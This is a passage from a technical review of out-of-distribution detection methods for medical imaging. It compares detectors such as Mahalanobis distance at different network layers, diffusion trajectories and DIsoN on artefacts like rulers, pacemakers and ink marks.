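The energy score's AUROC is below 0.5 in every setting. This agrees with OpenMIBOOD, where it was 0.48 on brain scans from another scanner and 0.20 on T2-weighted scans. However, with 100 in-distribution and 100 out-of-distribution scans, an AUROC can vary by about 0.04 in either direction by chance, so values of 0.47 or 0.51 cannot be distinguished from guessing.

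The design isolates changes in acquisition better than most of OpenMIBOOD because all the scans belong to the same collection, but it does not vary one setting at a time. A hospital that buys a new scanner may change slice thickness and exposure together, and the patients treated in later years may also differ. Zhao and colleagues also resample all the scans to a common resolution, which removes some of the difference in pixel spacing before the scans reach the network.

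Zhao and colleagues suggest a score made for survival models. The hazard h(tᵢ | x) is the probability that the event happens in time interval i for a patient who has reached that interval without it. With h̄(tᵢ) the average hazard of the training patients, their score, HazardDev, is:

s(x) = Σᵢ [h(tᵢ | x) − h̄(tᵢ)]

HazardDev is described as a measure of how much a patient's hazard curve deviates from the average. But it sums signed differences from the average hazards, and the sum of those averages is the same for everyone, so ranking patients by HazardDev is the same as ranking them by total predicted hazard. A patient with an unusually good predicted outlook gets the lowest score, however unfamiliar the scan is. Summing absolute or squared differences would match the description better.

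Ju, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models*, tested confidence in vision-language models. The team evaluated seven medical models of this kind and reproduced eight detection methods, with tests in three medical fields covering changes of diagnosis, modality and image quality, and everyday photographs as far-OOD. One reviewer for the MICCAI conference noted that no method dominated but that one called MCM stood out. MCM resembles the softmax baseline, with the similarity between an image's feature vector v and the vector tⱼ of each written class description in place of a logit:

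s(x) = 1 − maxⱼ exp(cos(v, tⱼ) / τ) / Σᵢ exp(cos(v, tᵢ) / τ)

Here τ is a temperature. A meta-reviewer asked that future work add established detectors that do not depend on language, so the study is weak evidence about whether MCM would beat a Mahalanobis distance on the same images. The success of a softmax score here therefore does not necessarily contradict OpenMIBOOD, where softmax ranked 17th. In both studies, the best method depends on the model and the shift.

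Ju and colleagues also used GPT-4o to help write more detailed descriptions of each class, with facts such as the lesion's appearance and location in the body. These descriptions helped most with covariate-shifted images. In some set-ups they made everyday photographs harder to detect, which the team attributes to the models' specialised medical training. On surgery video, too, images that would look absurd to a person were not always easy to detect.

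### Newer tests of near-OOD and far-OOD images

*Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (Abdi, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) separates changes of content from changes of source more cleanly than OpenMIBOOD. It uses sets of small medical images, most of them from the public collection MedMNIST. The near-OOD images come from withheld classes of the same dataset, and the far-OOD images come from the other datasets.

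Their detector uses a diffusion model without reconstructing anything. It adds noise to an image in five steps, and at each step t the network estimates the noise, ε(xₜ, t). The detector combines the total of these estimates with the total of their changes from step to step:

s(x) = ‖Σₜ ε(xₜ, t)‖ᵖ + ‖Σₜ ∂ε(xₜ, t)/∂t‖ᵖ

The exponent p is 3. A familiar image should follow a typical path towards pure noise, so the detector flags an image if its s(x) is improbable given the values for ID validation images. Both unusually low and unusually high values can therefore lead to a flag. The detector takes only five steps, so it needs 55 milliseconds per image, compared with 940 milliseconds for a reconstruction-based diffusion model.

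The table averages AUROC over the four datasets that all the detectors share: blood cells, skin lesions, bowel tissue and kidney cells. The published averages are not directly comparable because they cover six datasets for the new detector but only four for some of the others.

| Detector | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion trajectory, pretrained on one large dataset | 0.809 | 0.978 |
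| Energy-based model trained with synthetic outliers | 0.798 | 0.979 |
| Reconstruction with a diffusion model | 0.762 | 0.809 |
| G-ODIN | 0.575 | 0.853 |
| Likelihood under a generative model (GLOW) | 0.542 | 0.381 |

The diffusion trajectory and the energy-based model therefore perform almost equally well overall, but their scores differ widely on individual datasets. On kidney cells, the energy-based model scores 0.834 for withheld classes and the diffusion trajectory scores 0.646. On bowel tissue, the energy-based model scores 0.712 and the diffusion trajectory 0.921.

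G-ODIN's low near-OOD score fits OpenMIBOOD's results for confidence-based detectors. An energy-based model's strong result does not contradict them, because that model was trained on synthetic outliers, while OpenMIBOOD applied the energy score to ordinary classifiers. The far-OOD results repeat another of OpenMIBOOD's findings. With COVID-19 images as ID, the trajectory detector scored 0.893 on the withheld class but only 0.707 on images from different datasets.

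The diffusion model's training data mattered as much as the method. On withheld blood cells, a model trained on everyday photographs scored 0.597, one trained on blood cells 0.886 and one trained on bowel tissue 0.896. A model trained on all the colour datasets together scored 0.775. Abdi and colleagues conclude that a large, consistent medical dataset is better than a mixed one. But the choice of dataset is one more setting to tune. They say they used a model trained on kidney cells for greyscale images, but the chest X-ray score they report, 0.868, is the one they list for the model trained on bowel tissue.

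Some far-OOD images can be detected without a deep network. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), by employees of the medical software company VUNO, compared two detectors for separating ordinary retinal photographs from other medical images. One computed 39 hand-designed features, such as the roundness of the visible area and whether the corners are dark, and passed them to a collection of decision trees. The other was a small deep network. Both had an AUROC of 1.000. This is consistent with the perfect scores of many OpenMIBOOD detectors on heart and abdominal scans, and with the idea that basic image statistics are enough when the whole appearance changes.

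The task is much easier than usual OOD detection because both detectors were trained on labelled examples of the images to reject. The external test may also not be fully independent of the training data. The paper says that the test datasets were not used in training, but it lists the same skin and colonoscopy collections as sources for both.

The study's main argument for the simpler detector is speed. It takes 31 milliseconds per image, while the deep network takes 183 on the same processor. Loading the model and the image accounts for 173 of those 183 milliseconds, but a hospital system would normally keep the model in memory. Excluding loading, the deep network takes about 10 milliseconds and the simpler detector's hand-designed features take about 16.

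## Experiments that change one feature of the image at a time

OOD images from another collection usually differ from the training images in several ways at once, so a high OOD score does not show which difference caused it. Researchers at Oxford have therefore run experiments that keep the source of the images fixed and vary one feature, such as the presence of a pacemaker on a chest X-ray, the presence of a ruler beside a skin lesion, or the colour of ink on skin.

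### The same distance at every depth of a network

Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, measured where in a task model the Mahalanobis distance works best. They computed it after every operation in the network, from the first convolution onwards, whereas researchers commonly compute it at the last hidden layer, just before the logits.

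The researchers first tested artificial changes. They trained a network on CheXpert X-rays to tell an enlarged heart from pneumothorax, then added a grey square at a random position to held-out films. Each OOD film therefore had an ID twin that was identical except for the square. Larger squares were easier to detect, and the distance detected squares best in the early layers and poorly at the last hidden layer. A white ring was easiest to detect at a different depth. Fitting the layer weights to one shape made detection of the other worse.

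They then tested two natural changes. For the first, they labelled half of CheXpert's frontal X-rays by hand. They trained networks to recognise fluid around the lung on X-rays without medical devices, and used X-rays with pacemakers as the OOD images. For the second, they trained on men's X-rays and used women's as the OOD images. The table gives AUROC for two network designs, ResNet18 and VGG16.

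| Detector | Pacemaker, ResNet18 | Pacemaker, VGG16 | Women's films, ResNet18 | Women's films, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.584 | 0.583 | 0.570 | 0.566 |
| Ensemble | 0.597 | 0.600 | 0.583 | 0.577 |
| ODIN, tuned on OOD films | 0.661 | 0.703 | 0.604 | 0.644 |
| Mahalanobis, last hidden layer | 0.571 | 0.558 | 0.556 | 0.552 |
| Mahalanobis, sum of all layers | 0.645 | 0.660 | 0.643 | 0.630 |
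| Mahalanobis, sum without last hidden layer | 0.714 | 0.674 | 0.703 | 0.667 |
| Mahalanobis, best single layer | 0.751 | 0.764 | 0.722 | 0.763 |

Changing only the layer moves the Mahalanobis distance from last place to first. The Mahalanobis detectors came last in one CheXpert setting in the comparison by Berger and colleagues, which Anthony and Kamnitsas list among the studies that used the last hidden layer. That result may be due to the layer as much as the method, although a disease withheld from training could be hard to detect at any layer.

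The best layer depended on the type of OOD film. In ResNet18, pacemakers were easiest to detect after operation 51 and women's films after operation 44. The last row of the table is an upper bound on performance, because the best layer was chosen using the OOD films.

Anthony and Kamnitsas propose running several detectors at different depths. They divide the network into four branches, separated by the points where it shrinks its feature maps, and compute one score for each branch b:

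s_b(x) = Σₗ (dₗ(x) − mₗ) / σₗ, over the layers l in branch b

Here dₗ is the Mahalanobis distance at layer l, and mₗ and σₗ are its mean and standard deviation on the training images. Standardizing the distances keeps any one layer from dominating the sum. The system flags an image if any branch passes its own threshold. When films showing pacemakers and films of women both counted as OOD, the system reached a balanced accuracy of 71.4%, compared with 68.1% for the best weighted sum of layers. The gain is modest, and the researchers chose the thresholds using those same two OOD groups. More detectors also mean more false alarms. If each of four independent detectors flagged 5% of ID images, the system would flag about 19%.

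### Erasing the ruler

In *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024) trained networks on skin images without rulers and breast ultrasound images without text annotations. The OOD images were 250 skin images with a ruler and 228 ultrasound images with annotations. To remove the artefact from each OOD image, they outlined it, filled the area with pixels from elsewhere in the same image and smoothed the edges. They avoided generative models because these might have added a new artefact or changed the correct diagnosis. They could then run the task model on each image with and without its artefact.

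The study evaluated 16 detectors on two tasks: separating images with artefacts from images without them, and separating wrong predictions from right ones. The table gives AUROC for seven of the detectors on ResNet18. DICE is a confidence-based detector that removes some of the final layer's weights before computing the logits.

| Detector | Finding rulers | Finding errors, skin | Finding annotations | Finding errors, ultrasound |
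|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-branch Mahalanobis (first branch) | 0.807 | 0.617 | 0.774 | 0.539 |
| Mahalanobis (early layer) | 0.769 | 0.621 | 0.771 | 0.527 |
| Gram matrix | 0.536 | 0.548 | 0.636 | 0.514 |
| DICE | 0.685 | 0.678 | 0.580 | 0.709 |
| ODIN | 0.646 | 0.586 | 0.587 | 0.674 |
| Energy | 0.485 | 0.636 | 0.576 | 0.698 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.493 | 0.640 | 0.558 | 0.663 |

Feature-based detectors were generally better at finding the artefact, while confidence-based detectors were generally better at finding errors. Oh and colleagues found much the same split on histology images. On the skin images, however, the softmax baseline beat the Mahalanobis distance at finding errors by only 0.019, compared with 0.136 on ultrasound.

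The retouched images help explain the split. Some artefacts made the task model more confident, and some changed its diagnosis. A ruler may resemble a pattern associated with one diagnosis in the training images, in which case a confidence-based detector classifies the image as in-distribution. The Mahalanobis distance responds to the ruler, but an unusual appearance is a poor predictor of whether the diagnosis is wrong.

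The retouched images also revealed a weakness in scoring detectors by the errors they catch. Among the OOD images that passed a softmax filter, the share diagnosed correctly only because of the artefact was larger than before filtering. These count as successes under error detection, although the model might fail if rulers became associated with a different diagnosis.

Anthony and Kamnitsas recommend filtering first by Mahalanobis distance and then by softmax probability. In their tests, using both filters left the most trustworthy set of predictions but rejected the most images. If each filter independently passed 75% of ordinary images, only 56% would pass both.

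The AUROCs compare images containing an artefact with other images, rather than with retouched versions of the same images. If doctors tend to place rulers beside larger lesions, for example, lesion size could affect the AUROC. Comparing each image's OOD score before and after retouching would remove this problem.

### Changing only the colour

Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, tested whether an artefact is easier to detect when it resembles the part of the image that the classifier uses. They trained some networks to recognise an enlarged heart on ordinary X-rays, where the heart is bright, and others on X-rays altered to reduce the heart's brightness to a third. They then added squares covering 1% of the image and measured the Mahalanobis distance.

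With bright hearts, AUROC fell by an average of 6.3% as the squares went from bright to dark, while with dark hearts it fell by 4.3% as the squares went from dark to bright. Because the two sets of training films differed mainly in the brightness of the heart, this is fairly direct evidence that the features a classifier learns to use affect what a detector can find. The effect is named after an experiment in which people counting basketball passes between players in white overlooked someone in a black gorilla suit.

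In the experiment on skin images, the networks classified lesions as malignant or benign, and the OOD images had ink marks. Changing the colour of the ink was enough to change the detectors' ranking. Red is the ink colour closest to that of the lesions.

| Detector | Red ink | Green, purple or black ink |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 0.857 | 0.701 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.770 | 0.636 |
| ViM | 0.753 | 0.745 |
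| Ensemble | 0.731 | 0.724 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.698 | 0.687 |

The Mahalanobis distance fell from second place to last. Across all detectors and both kinds of real skin artefact (ink and coloured charts), AUROC fell by an average of 7.1 points for feature-based detectors and 1.5 points for confidence-based ones. Failing to flag these images matters because the classifier's accuracy was 20 points lower on images with purple ink and 9 points lower on images with black ink.

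Only 22 images had red ink alone. With so few images, the Mahalanobis score of 0.770 could be off by about 0.12 in either direction. The published confidence intervals are much narrower because they cover only the variation between 25 trained networks.

There were many more coloured charts, and they provide a better-controlled test because Anthony and colleagues digitally changed only the colour of each chart. Recolouring red, orange and yellow charts black lowered the Mahalanobis AUROC from 0.967 to 0.938. Recolouring the other charts to match the lesions raised it from 0.954 to 0.961. Colour therefore affects detection, but much less than the ink results suggest.

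Their explanation is that changing the colour moves an image's features mainly in directions where the training images already vary a lot, and the Mahalanobis distance gives those directions little weight. When they removed the five most colour-sensitive directions, identified using the charts, the AUROC for non-red ink rose from 0.636 to 0.758, while the AUROC for red ink hardly changed. Removing ten directions made detection much worse for both groups. The layer also mattered, since at some depths red ink was no easier to detect than purple or black.

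### Training a new network for every image

The detectors so far read features that the task model learned for its own purpose. Wagner, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *DIsoN*, instead train a new network for each test image. The network, which starts from the task model's weights, learns to separate that one image from the training images. The OOD score depends on R, the number of training rounds it needs:

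s(x) = −R

An image with an unfamiliar feature should be easy to separate from the training images and need few rounds. In each round, the hospital trains the network on the test image and the developer trains it on the training images. They then average their weights, 0.2 for the hospital and 0.8 for the developer, so neither has to send images to the other. Training stops once the network has classified the test image correctly five times in a row and at least 85% of the training images correctly. Random crops and rotations stop the network from memorising the test image. The main version compares the image only with training images of its predicted class.

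The table gives AUROC for this version and seven baselines. The histology images are from OpenMIBOOD. CIDER and PALM train the task model so that each class forms compact groups, then use the Mahalanobis distance. The detector fDBD measures how far an image's features lie from the boundaries between classes.

| Detector | Pacemakers | Rulers | Ultrasound annotations | Histology, near-OOD | Histology, far-OOD |
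|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIsoN | 0.839 | 0.880 | 0.666 | 0.690 | 0.983 |
| CIDER | 0.777 | 0.834 | 0.610 | 0.632 | 0.865 |
| PALM | 0.699 | 0.762 | 0.596 | 0.645 | 0.994 |
| fDBD | 0.679 | 0.619 | 0.591 | 0.581 | 0.827 |
| ViM | 0.677 | 0.706 | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.929 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.634 | 0.615 | 0.543 | 0.552 | 0.811 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.555 | 0.727 | 0.608 | 0.632 | 0.904 |
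| Deep isolation forest | 0.525 | 0.493 | 0.495 | 0.389 | 0.237 |

DIsoN ranks first on every test except far-OOD histology, but the ranking of the other detectors varies between tests. CIDER ranks second on all three artefacts and fifth on far-OOD histology. The Mahalanobis distance ranks seventh on pacemakers and third on annotations. On near-OOD histology, DIsoN has the highest AUROC for only four of the seven tumour groups.

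DIsoN's lead on ultrasound may depend on how the baselines were set up. In 2024, Anthony and Kamnitsas used an early layer to compute the Mahalanobis distance on the same annotation task and reported an AUROC of 0.771, well above both DIsoN's 0.666 and the 0.608 that Wagner and colleagues report for the Mahalanobis distance. The comparison is not exact because the two studies trained their networks differently and used different image splits. Still, choosing a better layer for the Mahalanobis distance might have improved detection on this task more than switching to DIsoN did.

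DIsoN takes between 40 seconds and four minutes per image, and the developer must keep the training data available for as long as hospitals use the model. Its false-alarm rates are still high. To catch 95% of the OOD images, it also flags 61% of ordinary chest X-rays, 40% of ordinary skin images and 68% of ordinary ultrasound images.

### Why the order changes

Layer depth explains some of the disagreements between benchmarks. But pacemakers were easiest to detect in the deepest quarter of both networks, though not at the last hidden layer, so it isn't enough to say that early layers detect changes of appearance.

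Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, offer a theory of why the last hidden layer does badly. Training rewards a classifier for features that separate its classes. A property that all the training images share, such as a stain or the absence of rulers, doesn't help separate them, so training does little to make the network represent it. In a network they trained on colon tissue, the 2,048 final features varied in the equivalent of only about five independent directions. An unfamiliar kind of image changes those features very little, which weakens any detector that reads them.

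By contrast, features from a general-purpose network had a false-positive rate at 95% TPR of 1% on images from other domains but 81% on unseen classes from the same domain, across eight collections of which only two or three were medical. The ranking of two sets of features can therefore reverse when the shift changes from contextual to semantic. Hong and colleagues likewise observe that Mahalanobis methods tend to do well on contextual shift and poorly on semantic shift.

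Confidence-based detectors can catch a change only if it makes the classes harder to tell apart, which lowers the classifier's confidence. If a change has no effect on the evidence for any class, the logits stay about the same and the detector misses it. If the change resembles evidence for one class, confidence rises and the detector rates the image as more familiar than an ordinary one. This would explain why the softmax baseline was at chance on rulers (0.493) but still useful for finding errors.

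Tuning data can change the ranking even when the detectors and the shift stay the same. Weights fitted to squares worked badly for rings. The same dependence affects the layer weights of OpenMIBOOD's winner, the example outliers in Cao and colleagues' chest X-ray benchmark, and the ink table, because Anthony and colleagues chose the best setting for each kind of artefact separately. On ResNet18, the nearest-neighbour detector had 330 possible settings and the softmax baseline had one. The table therefore shows what each detector could achieve with perfect tuning, which a hospital would not have.

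### Are the detectors answering the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that these failures have no simple fix. Feature-based detectors test whether an image's features are far from those of the training images, and confidence-based detectors test whether the classifier is unsure which label to choose. Neither tests whether the image comes from a different distribution. For example, they trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether detectors could identify dogs as out-of-distribution. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.537, because the features that distinguish cats from aeroplanes and trucks do not distinguish cats from dogs.

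One paper divides the errors of feature-based detectors into two main kinds. In the first, the features contain too little information to separate ID from OOD images. In the second, they contain enough, but irrelevant features obscure it. With networks trained on everyday photographs, keeping only the most useful feature directions raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But finding those directions required OOD images, and the directions that suited one OOD set made detection worse on others.

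The medical experiments support much of this argument. The diagnoses of images with rulers show that a classifier can assign high confidence to its label for an unfamiliar image. The results with squares and rings show that the best weighting depends on the change to be detected.

Li and colleagues call the error from indistinguishable features irreducible, but their tests use the features just before the logits. On pacemakers, moving to a better layer raised the Mahalanobis AUROC from 0.571 to 0.751, so the network still contained information that was hard to use from its last hidden layer. But the problem of irrelevant features remains, because a hospital that does not know which anomalies to expect cannot easily choose the right layer.

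DIsoN comes closer to answering Li and colleagues' question, because it learns new features to distinguish the test image from the training images. This may be why it did well on pacemakers. But every patient's image differs from the others in some way, so DIsoN relies on unfamiliar images being quicker to separate. Its AUROC of 0.690 on near-OOD histology suggests that they often are not.

The two groups also reach different conclusions about combining detectors, which can both be right because the groups have different aims. Li and colleagues added a Mahalanobis score to a softmax score and found no consistent improvement in OOD detection on photographs. Anthony and Kamnitsas recommend using both to keep only reliable predictions, which means removing unfamiliar images as well as likely errors.

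### Few artefacts and small test sets

These experiments cover only a few kinds of change, mostly objects added to an otherwise ordinary image: squares, rings, pacemakers, rulers, text, ink and coloured charts. A new scanner or stain alters the whole image, and such changes strongly influenced the rankings in OpenMIBOOD. DIsoN's histology tests include new scanners and stains, but most of those images also show different tumours.

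Some of the tests change more than one feature. Patients with pacemakers are probably older than other patients and more likely to have heart disease. Women's films differ from men's in body size and breast tissue. Only the tests that add squares and rings, erase artefacts or recolour charts use true matched pairs.

Several test sets are too small to distinguish detectors with similar scores. The ultrasound test for DIsoN has 56 ID images, so its AUROC of 0.666 has an uncertainty of about ±0.07, which is larger than its lead over CIDER. The two papers by Anthony and Kamnitsas, the ink colour study and DIsoN come from overlapping teams and share some images, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent studies.

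The design is also hard to extend to unfamiliar diseases. A researcher can fill in the skin under a ruler convincingly enough, but removing a tumour means inventing the healthy tissue that would have been there. A generative model could do that, but it might leave artifacts, and a detector might respond to those instead of to the absence of the disease.
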